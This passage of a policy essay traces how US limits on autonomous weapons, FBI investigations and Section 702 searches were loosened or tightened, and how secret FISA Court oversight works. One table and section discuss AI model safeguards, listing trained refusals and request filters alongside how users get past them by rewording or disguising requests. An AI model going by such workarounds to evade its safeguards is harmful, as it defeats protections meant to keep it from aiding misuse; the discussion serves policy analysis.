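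The directive requires every weapon it covers to leave its commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not say how much judgment is appropriate. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a person need not control the weapon manually or be "in the loop" for each attack. Somebody need only assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers, quotes the government's position that "appropriate" is a flexible term whose meaning can vary between weapons and even between functions of one weapon. The writers object that the institution that wants to use the weapon also decides what is appropriate. Outsiders also cannot check those decisions. A Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss how the review applied to any particular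 weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

The 2023 revision changed little. The official news article *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) described the directive's core as unchanged, and Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, called the edits "relatively minor". The department tightened the policy by adding its ethical principles for AI and a working group to help with reviews, but loosened it by exempting supervised weapons that defend drones.

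The principles may not restrict much in practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But the audit's director noted that the tenets come from a memo rather than a department instruction, and the office that promotes them had filled only three of its ten posts.

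On 5 June 2026, Trump ordered another revision of Directive 3000.09. His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required yearly reviews after that. It also told agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth how a rapid rewrite would prevent attacks on American troops and civilians. He also asked whether the Pentagon had studied the risk that adversaries would manipulate hastily fielded weapons into carrying out such attacks.

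The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for a more modest revision of the definitions. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update by 4 December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 version seems to remain in force. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon cites that version by date.

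The Pentagon has reasons to loosen the directive. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new military command that would begin operating by October 2027 and spread cheap drones and other unmanned weapons across the armed forces. Creating the command requires legislation, but the officials in charge wrote that if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". A command with this mission would probably see slow senior reviews as an obstacle, though it might want reliable weapons enough to keep the testing rules.

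### A ratchet or a swing?

The codes in the table compare each revision with the rule it replaced. A first written limit counts as a tightening because officials had no written limit before.

| Rule | Year | Revision | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI guidelines | 1976 | Require information pointing to violence and a federal crime | Tightening |
| FBI guidelines | 1983 | Lower the standard for a full investigation | Loosening |
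| FBI guidelines | 2002 | Let agents attend public events without a lead | Loosening |
| FBI guidelines | 2008 | Allow assessments without specific facts | Loosening |
| Foreign surveillance | 1981 | Executive Order 12333 replaces a stricter order | Loosening |
| Foreign surveillance | 2008 | Amended order permits wider sharing of intercepts | Loosening |
| Foreign surveillance | 2014 | PPD-28 protects foreigners and limits bulk data | Tightening |
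| Foreign surveillance | 2016 | Pentagon procedures define collection more strictly but allow longer storage | Mixed |
| Foreign surveillance | 2017 | More agencies can get raw intercepts | Loosening |
| Foreign surveillance | 2022 | Executive Order 14086 adds limits and a complaints process | Tightening |
| Lethal strikes | 2013 | Obama requires an imminent threat and near certainty | Tightening |
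| Lethal strikes | 2017 | Trump drops the imminent threat requirement | Loosening |
| Lethal strikes | 2022 | Biden restores most of Obama's conditions | Tightening |
| Lethal strikes | 2025 | Trump relaxes the rules again | Loosening |
| Directive 3000.09 | 2012 | Requires senior review of autonomous weapons | Tightening |
| Directive 3000.09 | 2023 | Adds AI principles and an exemption | Mixed |
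| Assassination ban | 1976 | Ford bans political assassination | Tightening |
| Assassination ban | 1978 | Carter broadens the wording | Tightening |
| Assassination ban | 1989 | Army lawyer excludes combatants and imminent threats | Loosening by reinterpretation |
| Assassination ban | 2011 | Justice Department takes a broad view of self-defence | Loosening by reinterpretation |

That makes ten loosenings, eight tightenings and two mixed revisions. Four of the tightenings are first versions, which could hardly have been loosenings. Without them, loosenings outnumber tightenings ten to four.

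How long the changes lasted is better evidence of a ratchet. Of the eight tightenings, later officials at least partly undid three within ten years (Levi's FBI guidelines and both Democratic presidents' rules for strikes), four lasted, and Executive Order 14086 is too recent to judge. Of the ten loosenings, only Trump's 2017 strike rules were undone within ten years, seven lasted, and two are too recent to judge. Excluding the recent changes, four of seven tightenings lasted, compared with seven of eight loosenings. This favours the ratchet theory, but reclassifying one or two cases would erase most of the difference, and the table counts a change of wording the same as the introduction of a new kind of investigation.

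The tighter limits that lasted were also ones that agencies could tolerate. The assassination ban and Directive 3000.09 each depend on a word that nobody has defined, so officials could keep the text and still do much of what they wanted. PPD-28 was more specific, but it mostly protected foreigners in ways that agencies could accept, and European governments and American companies had reasons to defend it.

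The pattern of change depends on which rules one studies. The FBI guidelines were loosened three times in a row, and no president of either party restored the 1976 standard. The strike rules changed direction each time the White House changed parties. The rules on foreign surveillance fit neither pattern well. A leak and a European court brought about the tightenings, Trump kept PPD-28, and Obama's officials approved the wider sharing of intercepts.

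Whether the FBI's rules have become stricter or looser also depends on the starting date. Every later version of the guidelines is looser than the one Levi issued in 1976, but even the 2008 version leaves agents more restricted than they were in 1975, when there were no public guidelines.

Looser rules may last when people come to depend on them, which could explain the difference between the FBI and the strike rules. Thousands of agents use assessments, and an attorney general who abolished them would risk blame for the next attack. The strike rules mostly determine how much the White House supervises a small number of operations, so a new president can reverse them without disrupting anyone's daily work. With only two cases, this explanation is a guess.

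## How limits built into software have fared

An executive directive works only if people obey it, but engineers can program a system to block a forbidden search without anyone's cooperation. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the law professor Lawrence Lessig argued that code regulates what people do, as laws, social norms and prices do. A law against reading someone's email threatens punishment afterwards, while a password can stop people from reading it, even if they have never heard of the law.

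A limit built into software may not hold more firmly than a directive or a statute, though that reasoning suggests it should, because some people can rewrite the code. The limit can bind an employee while her employer remains able to change it from inside. An FBI agent, for example, cannot change the search system she uses, but the FBI can tell its engineers to change it, usually without a vote or public notice.

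### How software holds a rule

| Control | What it does | How people get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Access permission | Determines who can open a system | A manager gives access to more people |
| Default setting | Determines what happens if the user changes nothing | The user changes the setting |
| Required justification | Makes the user enter a reason before continuing | The user enters a weak or false reason |
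| Log | Records who did what, so that auditors can check | The user does something that the system does not record |
| Trained refusal | Makes an AI model decline certain requests | The user rewords the request, or the developer retrains the model |
| Filter on requests | Blocks certain requests before the model answers | The user disguises the request, or the developer switches off the filter |

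Many of these controls depend on what the user enters. For example, the FBI's system blocks a search of Section 702 data if the agent says the only purpose is to find evidence of a crime. An agent who selects a different purpose can continue, even if that answer is false.

Filters are also easier for a developer to change than refusals. A refusal comes from the model's training, so removing it usually takes more training. A filter is a separate program, which the developer can switch off for one customer and leave on for everyone else.

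### How the FBI changed its search system

Justice Department lawyers began noticing a sharp rise in improper FBI searches around 2016, according to the department's inspector general. In 2018 the FISA Court ruled that the FBI's search rules, as its staff applied them, violated both Section 702 and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. The FBI responded in 2019 by requiring staff to give a reason each time they searched for an American. But staff could pick a ready-made reason from a list, and violations continued.

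Lawfare's *FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* reports that in April 2022 the FISA Court described more than 278,000 improper searches. Some of the searches were for suspects in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol and people arrested during the George Floyd protests, according to the opinion column Locke Step. The court warned that if the violations continued, the number of FBI employees with access to the data could be "substantially limited".

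The software's design had made mistakes easier to make and larger in scale. Searches included Section 702 data by default, so agents could search intercepted messages by accident. One bad decision with the batch tool could produce thousands of improper searches.

The FBI had already changed both features by the time the court wrote its 2022 opinion. In 2021 it changed the default, and that autumn it replaced the list of ready-made reasons with a box where users had to explain in their own words each search for an American. It also began requiring an attorney's approval for batches of 100 or more searches in June 2021, and added approvals for sensitive searches, such as those for politicians, in March 2022.

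The new box for the explanation appeared after the search ran but before the results were shown, and a few users found ways to open the messages without filling it in. In September 2023 the FBI moved the box so that users had to fill it in before the search would run. It also extended attorney approval to every batch of searches, and since then Justice Department lawyers have found only two searches in those batches that did not meet the legal standard.

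The FISA Court compared the three months after the new default took effect with a three-month period earlier in 2021. It found a "precipitous decline" in searches for Americans and considered the new default the only apparent explanation. Among the searches that lawyers reviewed, the share that failed the legal standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to under 1% in the year after April 2024. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not try to measure the effect of each reform separately, because the FBI had adopted so many within a few years.

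### What the official counts measure

The latest figure in the table comes from the FBI's March 2026 letter to Congress, reported in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

| Year to the end of November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

These estimates count search terms, not people, so an agent who enters one person's name, phone number and email address adds three to the count. Officials originally reported up to 3.4 million searches for 2021, counting a term each time it was entered, but later recalculated without the repeats. Justice Department lawyers reviewed about 9,089 searches for Americans between April 2024 and April 2025. That is more than the official count for either year the period overlaps, probably because the lawyers' figure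 still includes repeats.

The count for 2021 was also unusually high. It included about 1.9 million search terms relating to potential victims of foreign hackers, and the Justice Department found that those searches had followed the rules. Even excluding those terms, the count fell by nearly 90% the following year.

Agents' fear for their careers may also explain part of the later drop, and several FBI and Justice Department employees worried that agents were not running searches they should have run.

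### Searches that nobody counted

The official counts leave out the searches agents ran with the FBI's filter tool. The FBI did not treat choosing one of a foreign target's contacts as a query, so it did not ask for a reason or an attorney's approval and did not track these searches.

The Justice Department lawyers who review the FBI's searches cannot use the system themselves. They sometimes watch FBI employees use it during visits and training, and they learned of the filter around August 2024. In February 2025 they reported that choosing a person ran a new search, with that person's account as the search term. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) notes that the lawyers lacked the historical data to tell whether these searches had followed the rules. The FBI turned the filter off and promised to notify the court if it decided to restore the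 feature.

The court's ruling of 17 March 2026 suggests that the problem continued, but the opinion is still secret and the details come from press reports. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, citing Wired, reports that the court objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons and records that the 2024 Act requires. Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), relying on the New York Times and the Washington Post, describes a second FBI filter that the Justice Department seems to have approved, and similar tools at the NSA and CIA. The government used milder language in talking points obtained by Nextgov, saying that the proposed approach to certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies".

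If these reports are right, the official counts for 2024 and 2025 are too low by an unknown amount. Uncounted searches are unlikely to explain the fall in 2022, because agents would have needed to run over 2.8 million more of them that year than the year before to offset it. They could more easily explain the fall in 2024, which about 51,600 extra uncounted searches would offset. The approval requirement that took effect that April also gave agents a reason to prefer a tool that didn't require approval. No public evidence shows that they switched to the filter for this reason, but the missing records make it hard to rule out.

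The rise in 2025 is also ambiguous, because agents may have searched for more Americans or may have returned to the ordinary search box after the FBI turned off the first filter.

### What 99% compliance leaves out

FBI Director Kash Patel told a hearing that the FBI's searches, "per the FISA Court itself, are over 99 percent compliant", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*. The court reported a similar figure in March 2025. Justice Department lawyers had reviewed 4,732 searches that FBI employees had labelled as searches for Americans, and 31 failed the legal standard. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a fact sheet from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives a compliance rate of 98.9% and reports that auditors review all of these searches. It is dated two days after the March 2026 ruling.

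The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported in October 2025 that 127 of the 9,089 searches broke a rule (a compliance rate of 98.6%). Of the 127, 68 failed the legal standard, including 37 because of typing errors and 18 because the agent lacked enough facts to justify the search. Most of the others lacked an attorney's approval. This is a large improvement on 2021, but the inspector general relied on the Justice Department's judgments instead of examining individual searches.

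These percentages also leave out the searches that agents ran with the filter. If agents used it to run another 1,000 searches for Americans without the required approval, the compliance rate would fall from 98.6% to 88.8%. Agents might have been able to justify many of those searches if asked, but the searches would still have broken the approval rule.

A wrong label can hide a search in the same way. The system prompts users to state whether a search is for an American and requires a written reason only if they answer yes. In one set of reviews, lawyers examined 10,667 searches that users had labelled as not being for Americans and found that 64 of them were for Americans. Auditors check every search labelled as being for an American, but only a sample of the rest.

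The inspector general had only a year of searches since the 2024 Act to examine, and would not conclude that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past". The FBI was also moving its understaffed audit office into another division and had eliminated the senior post that led it.

### Changes that nobody chose

A programming mistake can also loosen a limit. The FBI generally has to delete unreviewed Section 702 messages five years after the certification authorizing their collection expires. In November 2020, a coding error in a software update stopped one system from automatically deleting emails and chats without attachments. The FBI kept 72,391,011 items from several kinds of FISA surveillance too long, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Employees opened 130,514 of them after the deletion date and passed on information from them 193 times.

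New software can weaken oversight too. If the NSA learns that a target is American or in the United States, it must stop the collection and report the case within five business days. In August 2024 it started moving these reports to a new system. Late reports rose from 63 between June and August to 889 between September and November. The government said the move had delayed the reports but not caused more targeting errors.

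In both cases, the written rule stayed the same and nobody decided to loosen it. This most resembles non-enforcement, except that the people in charge may not realise they have stopped enforcing it.

### One AI model with different safeguards

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 in September 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards, so what the model will do for a customer depends partly on which version Anthropic provides.

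Developers have a good reason to offer more than one version of a model. A security company might need help attacking its client's network to find weaknesses, and a criminal might ask for the same help. If everyone gets the same safeguards, the developer has to refuse the company or help the criminal. With two versions, it can give the company what it needs and keep stricter safeguards for the public. The FBI similarly lets only trained employees search Section 702 data.

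But a limit of this kind applies only to one version of the model. Researchers who find that the stricter version refuses dangerous requests have learned little about what customers can do with the other version. A claim that a model is safe to release is incomplete unless the developer specifies which safeguards the claim depends on and who will get the model without them.

The developer can also loosen the limit one customer at a time. Suppose its policy offers the less restricted version to "trusted customers with a legitimate need". Ten customers have it in January, and 1,000 have it by December. The developer may have had a good reason for approving each of them, but many more customers can now do what the policy restricts. A researcher who compared the January and December policies would miss this change because the wording is the same.

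Customers usually cannot change the limits built into software, so the limits are fairly binding on them, but the developer can change them internally. The customers who want fewer safeguards may also be among those who pay the most, which gives the developer a reason to trust them. This matters for governments as well as companies. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, for example, relies partly on technical safeguards.

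The same flexibility lets a developer tighten a limit faster than a legislature could. If a customer misuses the less restricted version, the developer can withdraw it the same day, as long as the model runs on computers the developer controls.

### Fast tightening and unnoticed loosening

The table lists the main changes to the FBI's systems by their effect on the limits, whether or not anyone intended it.

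| Date | Change | Direction | What prompted or revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Users must give a reason for searching for an American | Tightening | A FISA Court ruling |
| November 2020 | A system stops deleting some old messages | Loosening | The FISA Court described the error in 2024 |
| June 2021 | Large batches need an attorney's approval | Tightening | Repeated violations |
| 2021 | Searches exclude Section 702 data by default | Tightening | An order from the Justice Department's leaders |
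| September 2023 | Users must explain a search before running it | Tightening | Lawyers found that some users were avoiding the box |
| Unknown, discovered in August 2024 | A filter runs searches that nobody tracks | Loosening | Justice Department lawyers noticed the tool |
| Early 2025 | The FBI turns off the filter | Tightening | An order from Justice Department lawyers |

The FBI changed its default three years before Congress required it in the 2024 Act, and the number of searches fell within months. Earlier training and guidance had not stopped the violations. Engineers can change a default quickly once told to, but the FBI did not make this change until three years after the 2018 ruling.

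All the changes that tightened the limits were deliberate, while those that loosened them came from a coding error and a tool whose effect the FBI had not recognised. A history based on the FBI's announcements would therefore have included only the changes that tightened the limits. Nobody need have hidden the filter on purpose, since engineers add features to make a system more useful and may not ask whether a new button runs what a statute calls a query.

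Putting a software setting in a statute helps protect it, but still leaves some room to change it. The 2024 Act requires either that users opt in to searching Section 702 data or that the system have other controls that officials can reasonably expect to prevent accidental searches. The FBI could therefore replace the opt-in setting with another such control without asking Congress, although the FISA Court would still review its procedures.

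The FBI's search system probably restricts agents more than it did in 2020, even allowing for the filters. The new default prevented a very large number of accidental searches, and later reforms reduced errors among the searches the FBI recorded. But this evidence depends on lawyers outside the FBI who watched people use the software and had to report violations to a court. Outsiders who can see only an AI developer's published policies are much less likely to notice when a new feature or a longer list of trusted customers has loosened a limit.

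## Whether secret oversight stops loosening or hides it

The FBI fixed its search system partly because the FISA Court kept finding fault with it, so a secret court can enforce a limit. But the same court decides what surveillance laws mean, usually after hearing only from the government. In 2006 it let the NSA collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls under a law that covered only "relevant" records, and the public did not find out for seven years.

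### How the court reaches a decision

The Chief Justice of the United States chooses the court's 11 judges from the ordinary federal trial courts. The U.S. Code's *Designation of judges* requires that they come from at least seven of the country's judicial regions and that at least three live within 20 miles of Washington.

One judge usually decides a FISA application, and only the government's lawyers take part. Police also apply for ordinary wiretaps without telling the suspect, but a defendant can later challenge the wiretap in open court. People the government monitors under FISA rarely find out, and even those who face trial almost never see the application.

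The judge therefore depends on what the government discloses. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved all four. The inspector general then checked 25 other applications against the FBI's files and found apparent errors in every one.

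In 2015, the USA FREEDOM Act gave the court outside advisers who can argue for privacy. The presiding judges must name at least five people, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law. A judge normally has to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, but may decline by finding that an appointment would be inappropriate. The Congressional Research Service's *Reform of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts* had warned that making advisers mandatory could raise constitutional problems, because it might interfere with the court's control of its own procedures.

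Advisers have won some arguments and lost others. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review's *Order Appointing an Amicus Curiae and Briefing Order* (2016) appointed the lawyer Marc Zwillinger to advise on a case about the digits people dial after a call connects, which can include a bank account number. That court, which hears appeals from the FISA Court, ruled for the government. Another adviser warned that checking foreign travellers against Section 702 data could expose the names of Americans they knew. The FISA Court then restricted what the NSA could pass on. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) describes these restrictions and raises the concern that they go too far.

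The 2024 Act made the court's hearings easier to check by requiring transcripts and letting certain congressional leaders attend. But it also narrowed the advisers' role. They now argue for the civil liberties "of United States persons" rather than for civil liberties in general. They can address only the issues the judge identifies, so an adviser who spots a different problem may have no way to raise it.

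### Why the approval rate is misleading

From 1979 to 2012, the court rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications. Critics often cite this figure as proof that the court approves whatever the government wants.

The figure leaves out most of the negotiation. The government normally submits a draft about a week before the final application. The court's staff lawyers read it, question the Justice Department and tell the judge about any problems. If the judge seems likely to refuse, the government can revise or drop the draft, and neither counts as a rejection. In 2013 Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, told senators that 24.4% of the matters submitted over three months had changed substantially because of the court's questions or actions.

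Later statistics show some of these changes. In 2017 the court received 1,614 applications. It granted 1,147 without changes, modified 391, denied 50 in part and denied 26 completely. It denied 1.6% of the applications completely, but changed or denied more than a quarter in some way.

That does not prove the court is strict. A change might protect thousands of people or just require an extra report, and the court approved the Carter Page applications after the same kind of review. Judges also approve nearly all ordinary wiretap applications, so a high approval rate could reflect either careful lawyers or a lenient judge. A better test is what the court did when the government wanted something new.

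### How "relevant" came to cover nearly everyone

The NSA began collecting Americans' phone and internet records in bulk in 2001, as part of President George W. Bush's warrantless programme. The records were *metadata*, such as which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, rather than the content of messages. The administration later moved this collection under the FISA Court's authority.

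In July 2004 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly approved the bulk collection of internet metadata. She relied on a statute about devices that record whom a person contacts, which required the information to be relevant to a terrorism investigation. In May 2006 another judge, Malcolm Howard, ordered phone companies to hand over call records under Section 215, which also required relevance. He did not explain his legal reasoning in the order. No FISA Court judge wrote a full explanation of the phone programme until August 2013, after Edward Snowden had leaked one of the orders.

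The argument ran roughly as follows:

1. The FBI was investigating Al Qaeda and other groups, whose members used American phone networks.
2. Some of the phone companies' records therefore concerned those investigations.
3. Nobody could tell in advance which records these were, because analysts find unknown suspects by tracing their contacts through a complete set of records.
4. The complete set was therefore relevant.

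The government compared collecting the phone records to ordinary investigations, in which a court may order a company to hand over a large archive even though only a few documents will matter. But an ordinary demand has some limit, such as one company's accounts over three years. The argument for collecting the phone records had almost no limit, because it treated any record as relevant if collecting it helped complete the database.

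The judges accepted such broad collection partly because they restricted how the NSA could use the records. An analyst could search for a number only if there was reasonable suspicion that it was linked to certain terrorist groups. In 2012 fewer than 300 numbers met this standard. But an analyst could also look at the number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those people. If everyone had 75 new contacts, the last step alone would reach 421,875 numbers (75 × 75 × 75).

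Congress had restricted which records the government could obtain. Under the court's reading, the government could obtain nearly all of them, and the main limit became the procedures that the NSA applied and the court could amend in secret.

The American Civil Liberties Union was able to sue after the June 2013 leak because it was a Verizon customer and the leaked order concerned Verizon. Four months earlier, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the people suing could not show that the government would intercept their messages.

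In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York rejected the government's reading of Section 215, calling its concept of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". The law required records to be relevant to an authorized investigation, but the judges thought the government was storing them in case a future investigation needed them. The government also argued that Congress had accepted the secret reading by renewing Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. The court replied that Congress could not have approved an interpretation that the public and many members of Congress did not know about. In 2011 the leaders of the House Intelligence Committee had not shared a Justice Department paper describing the programme with other House members.

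The secret reading was at least arguable. At least 15 FISA Court judges had approved the programme, and a trial judge in New York upheld it in December 2013 after hearing both sides. In June 2015 a FISA Court judge disagreed with the appeals court and let the collection continue while the NSA prepared for the ban that Congress had just passed. In 2020, however, a second appeals court also held that the programme had violated FISA.

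So an open hearing in 2006 might have ended the same way. But opponents could have appealed, and Congress would have had to defend the programme in public. Congress banned the programme two years after the public learned of it.

### Violations that the court found

The court's response when agencies broke its rules is the best evidence in its favor. In January 2009, the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been comparing incoming phone records with a list of 17,835 numbers every day. Only 1,935 of those numbers, about 11%, met the standard of reasonable suspicion. Judge Walton concluded that this part of the rules had "never functioned effectively". From March 2009, the NSA needed the court's approval for each number it searched, except in emergencies. The court gave that decision back to the agency in September.

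Walton's order had an immediate effect, but by then the violations had gone on for more than two and a half years, while the court repeatedly renewed the programme based on inaccurate descriptions. The court restored the restriction on searches without reconsidering the broad meaning of "relevant" that had made the restriction so important.

A similar problem emerged in 2011. When the NSA intercepted messages from internet cables under Section 702, it sometimes collected bundles of messages in which only one concerned a target. Judge John Bates learned that the agency could be collecting as many as 56,000 purely domestic messages a year. In October he ruled that its handling of these bundles violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. He also complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major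 programme. The NSA then began to separate the riskier bundles and cut the time it could store this material from five years to two.

But in the same opinion, Bates allowed the NSA to search most of its other Section 702 messages for information about Americans, a practice its court-approved rules had banned since 2008. Someone who looked only at the court's rebukes would count the opinion as a tightening and miss this loosening, which Congress was still debating in 2026.

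Outside advisers contributed to the court's 2018 ruling against the FBI. That January, Congress had required agencies to record each term they used to search for an American, but the FBI did not separate these searches from its others. It had also searched for more than 70,000 identifiers linked to people with access to its buildings and systems, against its own lawyers' advice. The advisers argued against the FBI, and Judge James Boasberg agreed with much of what they said. The government appealed and lost in July 2019, and the FBI then agreed to label searches for Americans and require written reasons for them.

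In each of these cases the court got the agency to change its practices, but the court learned of the problem from the government. It has no investigators to watch analysts at work. If Justice Department lawyers had missed the violations, the court would probably have renewed the programmes again.

### The ruling of March 2026

On 17 March 2026 the court approved another year of collection under Section 702 but objected to the agencies' filter tools. The U.S. Code requires the government to send significant rulings to congressional committees within 45 days, and the Justice Department delivered this one in early April.

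Senator Ron Wyden wanted the ruling published before Congress voted on renewing the law. The Intercept (2026) reported that he told the Senate in April that the ruling had found "serious violations of Americans' constitutional rights". In a speech in the Congressional Record (2026), he argued that the law already required the government to declassify the ruling and that his proposal would only have made it do so sooner.

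Senator Ron Wyden agreed to support the extension to June. In return, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, would ask the administration to release the opinion within 15 days, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). Their letter gave a date of 15 May. The administration ignored the request, according to *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*, published by Wyden's office.

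In July Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, told senators in writing that he expected the opinion to be released "in advance of the statutory deadline", IBTimes UK reports. Wyden put that deadline at 13 September, 180 days after the ruling. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the deadline passed without a release. On 26 October Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded the opinion and asked to be told by 6 November which officials were responsible for the delay.

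An article in Homeland Security News Wire accuses the government of "breaking the law to hide its misconduct", but the legal deadline is less clear than this accusation suggests. Under the U.S. Code, the 180 days run from the start of the declassification review, not from the ruling. Congress added the limit in 2024 but left officials some control over when that period begins.

This defence gets weaker with time. The government promises in its public documentation to review opinions "within 180 days of issuance", according to the Wired article excerpted in Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. Cotton and Warner described the review as already under way in their letter of 1 May. If they were right, the 180 days ended by 28 October even on the reading that favours the government. The Director of National Intelligence can withhold an opinion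 to protect national security, but must then publish a summary of the opinion's legal interpretation. The administration had not published one by late October.

The provision contains no penalty for missing the deadline. EPIC, a privacy group, requested the opinion in October under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 24 November after getting no response. The opinion appears to have still been secret on 4 December. No result of the government's reported appeal is public either.

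Both sides of the argument can cite this episode. The court noticed that agencies were getting around a statute and ordered them to stop. But it let collection continue, and the ruling was still secret when Congress voted in April and June.

### A watchdog without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can tell the public some of what secret courts and agencies are doing. It has five seats, and its members can read classified material. In January 2014 the board concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorize the phone records programme, more than a year before the appeals court agreed. It also recommended outside advocates for the FISA Court, an idea that Congress partly adopted in 2015.

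In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members. That left one member, and the board needs three for a quorum. Two of the removed members sued, and in May 2025 Judge Walton, who had rebuked the NSA in 2009, ruled for them. An appeals court put the ruling on hold that July.

The board's staff can still do useful work. Their April 2026 report explained the FBI's filter tool in more detail than the public had seen before. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, they also obtained an assurance from the Justice Department that it was applying the wider definition of a communications provider only to services that an earlier ruling had excluded. But the report came from the staff, not a voting board, which suggests the board still had no quorum.

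The staff report also shows the limits of this kind of oversight. The Volokh Conspiracy's summary, published on 2 April, suggests that the FBI had dealt with the filter problem, because the bureau now records and restricts use of the tool. A week later, the New York Times revealed that in March the FISA Court had found serious problems with such filters.

### What outsiders get to see

| Ruling | What the court did | When the public learned of it |
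|---|---|---|
| July 2004 | Allowed bulk collection of internet metadata | November 2013, through an official release |
| May 2006 | Allowed bulk collection of phone records | June 2013, through a leak |
| March 2009 | Restricted the NSA's searches of phone records | September 2013, through an official release |
| October 2011 | Ruled against part of the NSA's collection but allowed searches for Americans | August 2013, through an official release |
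| October 2018 | Ruled against the FBI's search practices | October 2019, through an official release |
| March 2026 | Objected to filter tools but approved another year of collection | April 2026, through press reports; the opinion is still secret |

The public learned of the first four rulings within six months of each other, after Snowden's leak. Without the leak, people would have known less about both the secret reading of "relevant" and the court's efforts to control the NSA. In 2010, the government had set up a process for declassifying important rulings, but it had released nothing when the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) asked about it, according to FAS's *Move to Declassify FISA Court Rulings Yields No Results*.

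The government has since released dozens of opinions. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has announced the release of all the remaining decisions it judged to contain a significant interpretation of law. But officials choose which decisions count as significant and which passages to black out.

People who choose which rulings to reveal can make the same court look strict or weak. Suppose a court issues 20 important rulings, ten that loosen limits and ten that tighten them. Officials who want to show that oversight works might release eight that tighten limits and two that loosen them. A leaker who thinks the court is too lenient might do the reverse. Outsiders could not correct for either selection without knowing what was missing.

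Violations that nobody reported to the court are also missing, even from its classified files, so a judge with access to every opinion still could not say how often agencies had broken the rules. The public record shows that the court has forced agencies to change and that it has hidden at least one very large loosening of the rules, but not which happens more often.

More may be hidden. Wyden told the Senate in March 2026 that there was another example of "secret law" related to Section 702 (quoted in Schneier on Security, *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse*, 2026). He said that several administrations had refused to declassify it and predicted that Americans would be "stunned" at how long declassification had taken. He used the same word about the Patriot Act in 2011, two years before the phone records leak. That is a reason to take him seriously, but he has not said whether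 the matter involves a court ruling, and outsiders cannot judge how important it is.

### When secrecy itself is the breach

Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the country's intelligence agencies, dealt with secret rules differently. After Snowden's leak, Liberty, Amnesty International and other groups brought a case there challenging how one of those agencies, GCHQ, obtained messages from the NSA. The government said internal safeguards governed this, but it had never published them. It disclosed a short summary during the case.

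In December 2014 the tribunal ruled that the arrangement was lawful now that the public knew about the safeguards. In February 2015 it ruled that the arrangement had breached human rights law until the safeguards were disclosed. The February ruling was the tribunal's first against an intelligence agency since its creation 15 years earlier.

The victory changed little about what GCHQ could do. The government fixed the breach by publishing a summary, and the tribunal had examined the full rules in a closed hearing without the groups' lawyers. But the ruling established that a safeguard kept secret from the public could not make the surveillance lawful. The American appeals court similarly refused to treat Congress's votes as approval of a secret interpretation.

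The tribunal also enforced some of the rules that remained secret. In June 2015 it found that GCHQ had kept Amnesty International's emails longer than the agency's internal procedures allowed. The tribunal named the wrong organisation at first and corrected the mistake in July. Amnesty found out only because it had brought a case.

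## How AI developers have changed their own safety frameworks

AI developers publish their safety frameworks, so outsiders can compare versions, which they usually cannot do with the rulings of a secret court. But a developer can change its framework without approval from a judge or legislature. Twelve developers have published a framework, and seven of them had released at least two versions by the time *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced the changes.

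### What developers promise, and who can change it

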